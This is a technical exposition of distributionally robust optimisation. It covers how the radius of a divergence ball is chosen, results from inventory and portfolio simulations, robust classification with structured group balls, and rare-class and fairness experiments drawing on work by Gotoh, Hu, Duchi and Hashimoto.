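In the estimation example, every radius above 0.28 gives an estimate of 5. If later values turn out to be 100, the loss is 95, and no chi-squared or KL ball around the five observations would have given a higher estimate. Groups are often missing from realistic samples too. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population is absent from 37% of samples of 1,000, and no radius protects it in those samples. If the sample contains even one member of a group, the worst case can put all of the probability on that group.

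When a constraint limits the probability of a rare failure, a decision that fails on none of the observed examples has zero failure probability under every reweighting of them, so a larger ball can't require more capacity. Deo and Murthy show a related limit for ordinary optimisation on a sample. With 1,000 observations, the true failure probability of the chosen decision never fell below about one in 1,000, however strict the target.

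Total variation and reverse KL balls can include unseen outcomes, but their robust risk then depends heavily on which outcomes the user considers possible. Wasserstein balls also include unseen outcomes, but Deo and Murthy find that they make highly reliable decisions extremely expensive, because a ball of any fixed radius contains distributions with very heavy tails. Costs stay within a constant factor of the ordinary ones if the ambiguity set fixes the distribution of each uncertain quantity, such as demand at each distribution centre, and leaves only the dependence between them open. The tails of those distributions must then come from a model or from knowledge outside the sample.

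## Simulation studies: performance as the radius grows

In simulated inventory and portfolio problems, a small ball usually reduces the variance of the outcome considerably and barely changes its average. As the radius grows, each further reduction in variance worsens the average by more. Gotoh, Kim and Lim explain this pattern in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) and use it to choose the amount of robustness.

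### Why the variance falls before the mean worsens

Gotoh and colleagues subtract a penalty for divergence instead of fixing a radius. In terms of losses, they solve

$$\min_\theta\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]-\frac1\delta D_\phi(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n)\Big\},$$

where a larger $\delta$ means more robustness and $\delta=0$ stands for ERM. For chi-squared with no negative weights, the inner maximum is the variance-penalised loss described earlier, $\bar\ell+\tfrac\delta2 s^2$. The worst-case weights are $1+\delta(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$, so the same solution belongs to a ball of radius $r=\tfrac12\delta^2s^2$.

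With unlimited data, the robust solution therefore minimises $R(\theta)+\tfrac\delta2V(\theta)$, where $R$ is the expected loss and $V$ its variance. At the ordinary optimum $\theta^\star$, the slope of $R$ is zero but the slope of $V$ usually is not. A small step away from $\theta^\star$ thus changes the variance in proportion to the step, and the expected loss only in proportion to its square. If $g$ is the gradient of $V$ at $\theta^\star$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, the robust solution moves by about $-\tfrac\delta2H^{-1}g$, which gives

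$$\text{fall in variance}\approx\frac{\delta}{2}\,g^\top H^{-1}g,\qquad \text{rise in expected loss}\approx\frac{\delta^2}{8}\,g^\top H^{-1}g.$$

Each unit of variance removed raises the expected loss by about $\delta/4$, so removing the first units raises it by almost nothing. As the radius $r$ grows, the reduction in variance scales as $\sqrt r$ and the increase in expected loss scales as $r$.

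The exponential example from the statistical theory shows the whole curve. With mean 1 and loss $\tfrac12(\theta-X)^2$, the robust estimate is $1+\delta/(1+\delta)$.

| Chi-squared radius | $\delta$ | Estimate | Expected loss | Variance of the loss | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.009 | 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.504 | 1.83 | 0.69 |
| 0.034 | 0.2 | 1.17 | 0.514 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
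| 0.18 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.556 | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| 0.63 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 1.88 |

A radius of 0.009 lowers the variance by 9% and raises the expected loss by less than 1%. Increasing the radius from 0.18 to 0.63 lowers the variance by another 13% but raises the expected loss by 12.5%.

The table shows the variance of the loss on a single new observation. For someone who makes the same decision thousands of times under an unchanged distribution, most of this variance averages out, but the higher expected loss remains. Lower variance helps people who want to avoid large individual losses, and it makes the expected loss less sensitive to changes in the distribution.

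### What a finite sample adds

ERM's solution varies from sample to sample, which causes its excess risk of order $1/n$ in smooth problems. Robustness changes this variation, and Gotoh and colleagues show that the change can raise or lower expected loss by an amount proportional to $\delta/n$.

If the change is favourable, a little robustness can outperform ERM on average. The gain is proportional to $\delta/n$ and the offsetting increase in risk to $\delta^2$, so the best $\delta$ is of order $1/n$. The corresponding radius is of order $1/n^2$, far below the $\rho/n$ that covers sampling error. The improvement is also of order $1/n^2$, which is negligible next to ERM's excess risk of order $1/n$ and therefore consistent with Lam's theorem.

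If the change is unfavourable, the expected loss is lowest at $\delta=0$. In the exponential example, the excess risk for small $\delta$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2n}+\frac{3\delta}{n}+\frac{\delta^2}{2},$$

which any positive $\delta$ makes worse. Tuning by mean loss alone therefore tends to select a radius near zero, even when a slightly larger ball would reduce the variance at almost no cost.

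### The bootstrap frontier

In practice nobody knows the true distribution, so Gotoh and colleagues estimate the trade-off with the bootstrap. They draw datasets of size $n$ from the original sample, with replacement, and solve the robust problem on each for a range of values of $\delta$. They evaluate every solution on the original sample. For each $\delta$, the average result estimates the out-of-sample mean. The variance estimate is the average variance of the outcomes plus the variance of the mean across the bootstrap solutions. Plotting the two estimates against each other gives a mean-variance frontier.

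Gotoh and colleagues tested the method on an inventory problem. A shop buys units at 2 and sells them at 30, and unsold units are worthless. Demand is exponential with mean 10 in 70% of cases and mean 100 in the rest. They drew samples of 10, 30 and 50 demands, raised $\delta$ from 0 to 100, and measured the profit on new demands over many repetitions. As the sample size $n$ grew, the gap between the out-of-sample frontiers and the true one shrank roughly like $1/n$. The shape of the bootstrap frontier, which is what matters for choosing $\delta$, also became more accurate.

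The true frontier follows from the parameters. The best order is about 150 units, with an expected profit of 609 and a standard deviation of 1,301. Ordering 130 units instead lowers the expected profit by 0.7% and the variance by 18%. With 100 units the reductions are 5% and 44%, and with 50 units they are 24% and 83%. The robust order is smaller here because low demand causes the worst outcomes.

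The portfolio test used real monthly returns on ten industry portfolios. The investor's utility was $-e^{-R}$ for a portfolio return $R$, and each holding could range from −100% to 100% of wealth. Gotoh and colleagues used KL divergence to fit the portfolios on only 50 months of data from 1968 to 1972. The bootstrap estimate of expected utility was highest at $\delta=0$. At $\delta=3$, the estimated variance was 42% lower and the expected utility only 0.07% lower. That loss of utility is equivalent to giving up 0.07 percentage points of certain return every month, or about 0.8 points a year, which is small but not negligible.

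They judged values of $\delta$ between 2 and 5 reasonable, because beyond 5 the variance fell more slowly and the loss in average utility grew. They then tested the portfolios on three later 50-month periods, running up to March 1985. In all three, more robust portfolios had lower variance and lower average utility.

Average performance can also improve. In a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, the bootstrap estimate of the average log-likelihood was highest at $\delta=0.2$, where it was 1.1% better than for the ordinary fit and the variance was 33% lower. At $\delta=0.4$ the average was about the same as for the ordinary fit, and the variance was almost 40% lower. Choosing $\delta$ by the average alone would therefore have missed a further reduction in variance for a small loss in average performance.

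### Pricing protection by worst-case sensitivity

The same researchers generalise the trade-off to other ambiguity sets in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They define the worst-case sensitivity of a decision as the rate at which its robust risk rises when the set first starts to grow:

$$\lim_{\varepsilon\downarrow0}\frac{\text{robust risk at size }\varepsilon-\text{average loss}}{g(\varepsilon)}.$$

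The function $g$ matches the speed of the rise, so it is $\sqrt\varepsilon$ for chi-squared and KL, and $\varepsilon$ for total variation. The last column below shows the definition applied to the earlier example with losses of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6.

| Ambiguity set | Worst-case sensitivity | Five-loss example |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared ball | $\sqrt2$ times the standard deviation | 2.97 |
| Total variation ball | largest loss minus smallest loss | 6 |
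| All weights at most $1+\varepsilon$ | average loss minus smallest loss | 2 |
| Share $\varepsilon$ of the probability moved to the worst fifth of the data | average of that fifth minus the overall average | 4 |

In a second inventory simulation, the order quantity depends strongly on the choice of uncertainty set. Units cost 2 and sell for 10, and each unit of unmet demand costs an additional 4. The sample contains 100 demands from an exponential mixture, 90% with mean 10 and 10% with mean 100. ERM orders 24 units. A chi-squared ball of radius 1.7 raises the order to 44, because the largest losses now come from unmet demand. Capping the weights at 1.45 instead lowers the order to 18. This smaller order is robust by the measure based on the weight cap, but it lengthens the tail of large losses and is more fragile than the ERM order by the chi-squared measure.

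| Chi-squared radius | Expected profit on the sample | Worst-case sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 211 |
| 0.114 | 10.3 | 190 |
| 1.7 | 3.3 | 186 |

*Robustness Measures* treats the price of robustness in this example as high, because expected profit falls by 22% at the first step while sensitivity falls by only 10%. These percentages exaggerate the price because the average profit is small compared with its spread. In absolute terms, expected profit falls by 2.9 and the standard deviation by about 15. The second step is a much worse trade-off, lowering expected profit by another 7.0 and the standard deviation by only about 3.

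Changing the problem can reduce sensitivity with less loss of expected profit than enlarging the ball. Suppose the shop can return unsold units for 0.75 each and pays a fee equal to the expected refund. At an order of 44, this option lowers the sensitivity from 186 to 178 without changing the expected profit. A real supplier would probably charge more than the expected refund.

The choice of set also affects portfolios. One test used 1,082 months of returns on 30 industry portfolios to minimise the average loss in the worst 10% of months. Total variation balls gave the best trade-off when total variation sensitivity measured the protection, and capped weights did so under their own measure. Chi-squared came between them in both comparisons. A frontier therefore helps users choose a radius only if it measures a kind of fragility they care about.

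### Reading the radius as a chance constraint

A radius of 0.01 means little to a portfolio manager, so Ma, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint*, translate the radius into a limit on the probability of a large loss. They compare the robust problem with one that maximises expected return under the central distribution, subject to such a limit. They treat the radius and the limit as giving similar protection if the two problems have the same optimal value. In their illustration, a radius of 0.01 might correspond to at most a 2% chance of a return below −13%.

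For example, suppose a fund has an expected monthly return of 1% and a standard deviation of 5%. The investor can put any share of the money into the fund and hold the rest in cash, which earns nothing. If returns are normal and the chance of losing more than 5% must be at most 1%, the investor can put up to 47% into the fund, for an expected return of 0.47%. The robust problem has the same optimal value at a chi-squared radius of about 0.0056.

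If the returns instead follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same mean and variance, only 41% can go into the fund, and the matching radius rises to about 0.007. Heavier tails thus require a larger ball for the same nominal protection when the loss is rare enough. But if the permitted probability is 5%, the heavy-tailed distribution needs the smaller radius, 0.0004 compared with 0.0019, because at equal variance it has fewer moderate losses.

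Equal values also don't guarantee equal decisions. At the matching radius, the robust investor in this example puts everything into the fund. With normal returns, the chance of losing more than 5% is then 11.5%, not 1%. The translation helps to explain the size of a radius, but an investor who needs a firm limit on losses should impose it directly. Ma and colleagues' analysis supports this, since they find that the chance-constrained problem always performs better when the holdings are unbounded.

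### Rules for choosing the radius

The rules differ in what they ask the user to supply and in what they optimise.

| Rule | What the user supplies | Radius selected |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | a probability such as 95% | smallest ball that contains the true distribution with that probability |
| Mean loss | nothing beyond the data | lowest estimated expected loss |
| Frontier | an acceptable trade-off | point beyond which further protection costs too much |
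| Target | the highest acceptable expected loss | largest ball whose robust risk meets the target |

The confidence rule performed worst in the portfolio study. Confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% gave $\delta$ values of 55, 58 and 63, more than ten times the range the frontier suggested. These portfolios had low variance in the later periods, but Gotoh and colleagues found a substantial loss of expected utility. They object that the rule takes no account of the decision or its losses.

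Much of the excess comes from requiring confidence in the whole distribution. The 50 months are 50 distinct outcomes, so the chi-squared approximation for categories gives a radius of roughly 0.66 at 95% confidence. Owen's result for a single average gives a radius of only 0.038. Since $\delta$ grows roughly with the square root of the radius, this smaller ball would correspond to a $\delta$ of about 14 or less, which is still above the recommended range but much closer to it.

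Choosing the radius by mean loss, through cross-validation or the bootstrap, gave $\delta=0$ for the portfolio and $\delta=0.2$ for the logistic regression. This is reasonable if the distribution will stay the same and only the average matters. But the rule undervalues robustness when the distribution is likely to change, because held-out data from the training distribution cannot be used to measure how much robustness helps under a different one.

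The frontier shows this trade-off, but the user must still choose a point on it. Under the target rule, which Gotoh and colleagues credit to Brown, De Giorgi and Sim, the user instead sets a limit on expected loss, and the rule picks the largest ball that meets it. In the exponential example, a limit of 0.85 gives a radius of about 0.034, and a limit of 1.28 gives 0.18. A generous limit can therefore lead to a very conservative decision.

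### Limits of simulated evidence

In a simulation the distribution is known, so researchers can calculate the true performance of a decision and repeat the experiment on fresh samples. Real returns allow only a few tests. The three later periods in the portfolio study come from a single market history, and the bootstrap frontier cannot reflect any event missing from the original 50 months.

However, both inventory simulations assume that future demand follows the same distribution as the sample, which favours small radii. They measure protection against sampling error, while a radius as large as 1.7 makes sense only as protection against a change in the demand distribution.

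In the second inventory problem, 10% of demands under the true mixture come from the high-demand group. ERM's order of 24 then has an expected profit of 20.4 and a standard deviation of 146. The robust order of 44 has an expected profit of 10.3, about half as much, and a standard deviation of 139, which is 5% smaller. But the robust order's expected profit stays at about 10.3 whatever the share of the high-demand group, while the order of 24 makes an expected loss of 17.3 if that share rises to 30%. The robust order has the higher expected profit once the share exceeds 15.4%, and a divergence ball with a radius of only 0.016 is large enough to include that shift.

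## Classification: why a large ball can return the ordinary classifier

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate but train it on a smoother loss that is easier to optimise. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) show that this difference undermines DRO over large divergence balls. Robust and ordinary training based on the error rate rank classifiers in the same order until the worst-case error reaches 100%. With a smoother loss, robust training still targets the classifier that is best for the training distribution, but becomes more sensitive to outliers.

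### The worst-case error rate

The 0-1 loss is 1 when the predicted class is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its average is the error rate $e$. The worst case moves weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. It can give every example within each group the same weight, because averaging the weights within a group leaves the weighted error unchanged and, since $\phi$ is convex, never increases the divergence.

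The misclassified examples therefore behave like a group with share $e$, and the earlier formula for a change in a group's share gives the worst-case error rate $q$ over a chi-squared ball:

$$q=\min\Big\{1,\;e+\sqrt{2r\,e(1-e)}\Big\}.$$

At $r=0.5$, an error rate of 0.10 becomes a worst-case error rate of $0.10+\sqrt{0.09}=0.40$. The KL ball has no such closed formula, but the same argument reduces the problem to one equation in $q$.

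| Ordinary error | Worst case, chi-squared radius 0.5 | Worst case, KL radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.3% | 13% |
| 1% | 11% | 22% |
| 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 60% | 66% |
| 30% | 76% | 78% |
| 50% | 100% | 95% |

Each column rises with the ordinary error. For chi-squared, the formula is concave in $e$ and its slope is still $(1+2r)/2$ at the point where the formula gives 1, so the worst-case error rises until it reaches the cap. Hu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, for any f-divergence, if one classifier has a worst-case error below 100%, a second classifier has a higher worst-case error exactly when it has a higher ordinary error. This holds on a sample as well as in the population. Choosing a regularisation strength by worst-case error therefore selects the same value as choosing it by ordinary error, as long as the cap doesn't affect the choice.

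The formula is the variance penalty applied to the 0-1 loss, whose variance is $e(1-e)$. The error rate determines both the average loss and its variance, so a slightly higher average loss can't be traded for a lower variance, as it can in the inventory and portfolio problems.

The cap applies once $e\ge1/(1+2r)$, when the ball is large enough to put all the weight on the classifier's mistakes. At a radius of 4.5, every classifier with an error rate of at least 10% has a worst-case error of 100%, so the robust objective is the same for a classifier that errs on 10% of examples as for one that errs on 60%. The ordinary solution is still one of the robust solutions, but no longer the only one.

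Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, trace the reduction to earlier work on chance constraints, where the event is a failure instead of a misclassification. They add that a robust guarantee can still require more data, even though ERM already solves the robust problem on the sample. At a chi-squared radius of 0.5, halving the target worst-case error from 5% to 2.5% cuts the permitted ordinary error almost to a quarter, from 0.23% to 0.06%.

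If some classifier in the set makes no errors, the sample size needed for a worst-case error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $r/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$ once $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $r$. If every classifier makes errors, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case error takes a sample of order $(1+r)/\varepsilon^2$, which depends on $\varepsilon$ in the usual way. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that empirical risk minimisation (ERM) achieves both rates up to logarithmic factors, so robustness takes more data but not a different training method.

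KL balls inflate rare errors far more. At a KL radius of 0.5, a worst-case error rate of 5% requires an ordinary error rate below one in a million. How much data robust classification needs under KL is still an open problem.

### Surrogate losses and unrestricted models

The 0-1 loss is hard to minimise because small changes in the parameters usually leave it unchanged, so training uses a surrogate loss instead. In binary classification, the model outputs a score whose sign is the predicted class, and the margin $m$ is the score multiplied by the true label, $+1$ or $-1$. A positive margin means a correct prediction. Common surrogates are the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, the hinge loss $\max(0,1-m)$ and the exponential loss $e^{-m}$. With more than two classes, the usual choice is cross-entropy.

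These losses are classification-calibrated, which means that if the model can be any function and we know the true distribution, minimising the expected surrogate loss gives the Bayes classifier. This classifier predicts the most probable class for every input and has the lowest possible error rate. Theorem 2 of Hu and colleagues extends this property to the robust problem. It assumes a differentiable $\phi$, an unrestricted model, the true distribution instead of a sample, and a calibrated loss that treats all classes alike.

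The main argument in the proof is by contradiction. Suppose 70% of cases with a certain input are positive, but the robust classifier predicts negative. The positive cases then have the higher loss, and the worst-case weights never fall as the loss rises, so the positive cases still have most of the weight after reweighting. The classifier could therefore lower its weighted loss by predicting positive.

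The robust model can differ from the ordinary one in its confidence. If all the data share that one input, ERM with the logistic loss predicts a 70% chance of a positive. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.02 lowers the prediction to 61%, and a radius of 0.095 or more lowers it to 50%. Below that radius, the predicted label doesn't change. At 50% the score is zero, a tie that the argument above does not resolve.

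Theorem 2 guarantees that every robust solution agrees with the Bayes classifier on inputs that have positive probability under the worst-case distribution. With a chi-squared ball, that distribution can give some inputs zero probability, and the theorem guarantees only that one of the robust solutions agrees with the Bayes classifier on those inputs. Under KL with bounded losses, every input keeps positive probability, so all robust solutions agree with the Bayes classifier.

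### Steeper losses

Real models come from a restricted class and learn from a finite sample. Theorem 3 covers this case for any differentiable loss and any model, including a neural network, that has a single real-valued output and is differentiable in its parameters. Every stationary point of the robust risk (a point where its gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss.

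At such a point, the gradients of the individual losses, multiplied by the worst-case weights, add up to zero. The weights depend only on the losses, so we can write $w_i=h(\ell_i)$ for some non-decreasing function $h$. Now define a new loss by its derivative with respect to the model's output $\hat y$,

$$\frac{\partial\ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial\hat y}=h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\hat y}.$$

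The unweighted gradients of the new loss equal the weighted gradients of the old one, so they also sum to zero. If the model is linear and the original loss is convex, both problems are convex, and the stationary point is a global minimum of each.

The logistic loss shows how much steeper the new loss can be. Under KL, the weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. If the multiplier $\lambda$ is 1 at the solution, the weight of an example with margin $m$ is proportional to $1+e^{-m}$. Multiplying this by the slope of the logistic loss gives

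$$(1+e^{-m})\cdot\frac{-e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}=-e^{-m},$$

which is the slope of the exponential loss. Under the logistic loss, an example with a margin of −5 pulls on its score about twice as hard as an example on the decision boundary. Under the exponential loss it pulls 148 times as hard. A single mislabelled example far from the boundary can therefore have a large effect.

Hu and colleagues also show that if a convex margin-based surrogate is calibrated, so is its steeper version, provided that examples on the decision boundary have positive weight. KL always satisfies this condition. They conclude that robust training has the same target as ERM, which is the best classifier for the training distribution.

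Calibration guarantees the right labels only for unrestricted models. A linear model often cannot represent the Bayes classifier, in which case two calibrated losses may produce different boundaries with different error rates. The steeper loss also depends on the robust solution, so nobody can write it down before training. Theorem 3 therefore doesn't rule out that a robust linear classifier handles some shifts better than the ordinary one, but it gives no reason to expect this in general.

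The theorem also applies to regression, but there the model is normally trained and evaluated with the same loss, such as the squared error. Putting more weight on large errors therefore directly reduces the worst-case evaluation loss. For the five values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, moving the estimate from 2 to 5 lowers the largest squared error from 64 to 25. In classification, the same emphasis reduces the worst-case surrogate loss but may not reduce the worst-case error rate. Even for regression, Hu and colleagues warn users to make sure that the data contain no outliers.

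### Restricting the shift to named groups

Besides the mismatch between the two losses, the results depend on the freedom of the weights. An ordinary divergence ball is unstructured, in that it can give any example a high weight because its loss is high. Hu and colleagues propose a structured ball in which all examples in a group named in advance have the same weight. It represents a subpopulation shift and is a form of group DRO. If group $g$ has share $p_g$ and weight $w_g$, the chi-squared version requires

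$$\sum_g p_g\,\tfrac12(w_g-1)^2\le r.$$

With $e_g$ as the error rate on group $g$ and $e$ as the overall error rate, the worst-case error is

$$e+\sqrt{2r}\,\Big(\sum_g p_g(e_g-e)^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

as long as no weight turns negative. The penalty now depends on how much the error rate differs between groups, so the worst case can rank classifiers differently from the ordinary error. Suppose that one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, and consider two classifiers at a radius of 0.5.

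| Classifier | Error on large group | Error on small group | Ordinary error | Worst case, unstructured | Worst case, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 45% | 9% | 38% | 21% |
| B | 12% | 12% | 12% | 44% | 12% |

A has the lower worst-case error over the unstructured ball, as Theorem 1 implies, but B has the lower worst-case error over the structured ball. In the structured worst case, the small group's share rises to 40%, and B has the lower error once that share exceeds 17.5%. The unstructured ball includes this shift, but also far more damaging reweightings that concentrate weight on each classifier's mistakes wherever they occur.

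Unlike a divergence ball alone, the restriction requires someone to name the groups, label every training example with its group, and judge that future changes will affect only the groups' shares. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping by class, by subcategory (such as types of flu within a single diagnosis), or by the time and place of data collection. If the distribution changes within a group, the structured ball does not protect against that change. If the groups are badly chosen, a classifier can do well on each of them and still fail on a smaller population inside one.

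Adding group weights requires little extra computation, since there are usually far fewer groups than examples. To choose the radius, Hu and colleagues suggest estimating the ordinary risk and the spread between groups by cross-validation, then increasing the radius as long as the fall in spread justifies the rise in ordinary risk. Later work applies similar sets to adversarial training, which trains on deliberately perturbed inputs. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) uses a chi-squared set to make robustness more even across classes.

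### The experiment with linear classifiers

Hu and colleagues compared ERM, the unstructured ball and the structured ball on eight datasets, ranging from 748 blood-donation records to 70,000 handwritten digits (MNIST). They trained linear models with cross-entropy loss and an L2 penalty, choosing the penalty's strength by cross-validation. The balls were KL balls of radius 0.5, which allow a group's share to grow from 10% to about 50%. They averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data.

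They measured the ordinary test error and a group-reweighted error, which is the highest test error over a structured ball of the same radius. In the first set of tests, the groups were the classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary error: ERM | Unstructured | Structured | Group-reweighted error: ERM | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4% | 26.7% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
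| adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| fourclass | 24.0% | 25.7% | 27.2% | 36.9% | 38.0% | 29.5% |
| phishing | 6.1% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| 20news | 28.9% | 30.6% | 34.7% | 44.1% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| mnist | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

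For the second set, they merged the classes within each of four datasets into broader ones and used the original classes as groups. On MNIST, for example, the task was to separate odd from even digits, with the ten digits as groups.

The unstructured ball had a higher average ordinary error than ERM in all 12 comparisons. Its group-reweighted error was also higher in nine of them and the same on adult, but it was lower on blood and letter with classes as groups, by 8.8 and 1.9 points. The blood result is unstable, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points in the error across splits.

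The structured ball lowered the group-reweighted error in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but the test favoured it by using the same groups, divergence and radius as its training. The comparison between ERM and the unstructured ball is more informative, since neither used the group labels in training.

Using the structured ball for robustness to group shifts also raised the ordinary error, by between 2.7 and 16.7 points, except on phishing. On adult, the ordinary error rose by 3.4 points while the group-reweighted error fell by 11.3 points. On satimage with classes as groups, the ordinary error rose by 7 points with no reduction in group-reweighted error. The largest increase in ordinary error was on letter with merged classes, from 17.5% to 34.2%, while the group-reweighted error fell from 52.1% to 43.0%.

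Hu and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to outliers may explain the poor results of the unstructured ball, but their measurements of the surrogate loss suggest another possible cause. On blood and fourclass, and on satimage and letter with merged classes, the unstructured ball's average test loss was 0.69, or about $\ln 2$, which is the logistic loss of a model that gives both classes a 50% chance on every example. Such a model scores every example zero, so all losses are equal and no reweighting can raise the average. With a large ball, a linear model can therefore minimise its worst-case loss by barely distinguishing between examples, and its predicted labels then depend on very small differences in the scores.

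The method succeeded by its own criterion, the worst-case surrogate loss over the unstructured ball. On the blood dataset, this loss was 0.69, compared with 1.04 for ERM, even though the method's ordinary error rate was more than four percentage points higher than ERM's.

With a smaller ball, the unstructured method stayed closer to ERM. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with chi-squared balls of radius 0.25 (0.5 in their scaling), which allow a group's share to grow from 10% to 31%. The unstructured method's ordinary error was within one point of ERM's in nine of the 12 comparisons. On satimage with classes as groups, the gap in ordinary error shrank from 5.6 points to 1.6. The unstructured method lost its advantage in group-reweighted error on blood, where it scored 49.1% against ERM's 47.4%, but kept a small one on letter with classes as groups, at 25.6% against 26.5%.

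## Experiments with models too small to fit all the data

In most experiments with models that cannot fit every training example, using a divergence ball lowers the error on rare or difficult groups, with little increase in error on common ones. The radii that work well are usually far larger than those needed to account for sampling error. These results are more favourable than those of Hu and colleagues, who mostly found higher errors with an unstructured ball.

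### Rare classes in protein and news data

Duchi and Namkoong's 2016 paper on variance regularisation includes one simulation and two classification tasks. In the simulation, the loss is

$$\ell(\theta;x)=\tfrac12\|\theta-v\|^2+x^\top(\theta-v),$$

where $\theta$ and $v$ have 50 coordinates and $x$ is pure noise with mean zero. At $\theta=v$ the loss is zero on every example, so the best model also has no variance, and Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that this favours their method. They set the radius with the conservative confidence formula described earlier.

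With 500 examples and noise of size up to 1 in each coordinate, ERM's excess risk averaged 0.0084, while the robust method's was zero to 12 decimal places. With 100 examples, the averages were 0.042 for ERM and 0.0076 for the robust method. With so few examples in 50 dimensions, there is about an even chance that some small move away from $v$ lowers the loss on every example at once, and such a move lowers the loss under any reweighting of the examples.

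The first real dataset contains 6,590 short protein sequences. The task is to predict whether HIV-1 cuts a sequence in the middle, which happens in 21% of cases. Duchi and Namkoong trained a linear classifier with logistic loss on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, over 50 random splits. The classifier has 50,960 coefficients, more than eight times the number of training examples. But a limit on the sum of their absolute values prevents it from fitting all the training data, and ERM's average training loss stays at 0.16.

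| Radius | Test error | Error on rare class | Error on common class | Test logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% | 0.171 |
| 0.017 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% | 0.176 |
| 0.17 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% | 0.194 |
| 1.7 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% | 0.303 |

At the largest of these radii, the models made on average between five and six fewer errors per test set of 659 sequences on the rare class, and less than one additional error on the common class. The results varied considerably between splits because the test sets were small.

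Duchi and Namkoong could not explain why the error rate fell while the logistic loss rose. One possible reason is that the ball adds weight to misclassified examples, many of them from the rare class. The classifier then finds more examples of that class, but its predicted probabilities fit the data less well. Lowering the threshold for predicting the rare class would be a simpler way to shift errors between the classes, but Duchi and Namkoong compared their method only with other regularisers.

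The second dataset, the Reuters corpus, has 804,414 news documents in four overlapping categories. The rarest, Economics, contains 15% of the documents. Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on a tenth of the documents and tested them on the rest. Precision is the share of documents the classifier labels Economics that belong in that category, and recall is the share of Economics documents that the classifier finds.

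| Radius | Economics precision | Economics recall | Overall precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 89.0% | 67.6% | 92.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.012 | 87.8% | 70.4% | 93.0% | 91.7% |
| 0.12 | 87.6% | 72.4% | 93.5% | 92.4% |
| 1.2 | 86.6% | 76.8% | 94.2% | 93.4% |
| 12 | 74.8% | 79.7% | 91.2% | 91.9% |

When the radius rises from 0 to 1.2, the model finds about 10,000 more Economics documents in the test set and adds about 3,900 false labels. At the next step, a radius of 12, it finds only 3,200 more documents and adds about 16,000 more false labels.

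Neither experiment added outliers or label noise, and both report results for a range of radii instead of selecting one in advance. The radius is written as $\rho/n$, with $\rho$ between 100 and a million, whereas a $\rho$ below 2 is enough for 95% confidence in a single average. The largest gains on rare classes therefore come from balls much wider than sampling error. The variance formula may still be nearly exact at some of these radii, since it stays accurate for large balls when most losses are low and a few are high.

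### Groups that shrink when a model serves them badly

In the Reuters experiment, the classifier's performance does not affect the rare category's share of the data. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services whose users can leave. If a speech recogniser works poorly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it, so the next version has less of their data to learn from and may serve them worse.

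Let $N_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and $R_k$ the group's expected loss. Then

$$N_k^{(t+1)}=N_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k,$$

where $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of new users. After each round, the service retrains its model on the current users' data.

A model that treats the groups equally at first may not continue to do so. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, the users in one group want the answer −1 and those in the other want 1. The model gives everyone the same number, and the loss is the squared distance between that number and the answer the user wants. A share $e^{-R_k}$ of each group stays, where $R_k$ is the loss of group $k$. When the groups are the same size, ERM gives 0, so both groups have a loss of 1 and 37% of each stay.

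Now suppose one group becomes 1% larger and the other 1% smaller. ERM moves its answer to 0.01, which lowers the larger group's loss to about 0.98 and raises the other's to about 1.02. After the next round the imbalance is 1.1%, and it keeps growing by about a tenth per round while it is small. A ball just large enough to restore the smaller group to half the weight would keep the answer at 0. Both groups would then keep 37% of their existing users and gain the same number of new ones, so the imbalance would shrink by 63% per round.

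The service only has to set a minimum share $a$ to choose the ball. The group-share formula then gives a chi-squared radius of $(1-a)/(2a)$, which stays fixed as the sample grows. Hashimoto and colleagues use a larger ball than necessary. For a minimum share of 20%, a radius of 2 is enough, but their training formula corresponds to a radius of 16.

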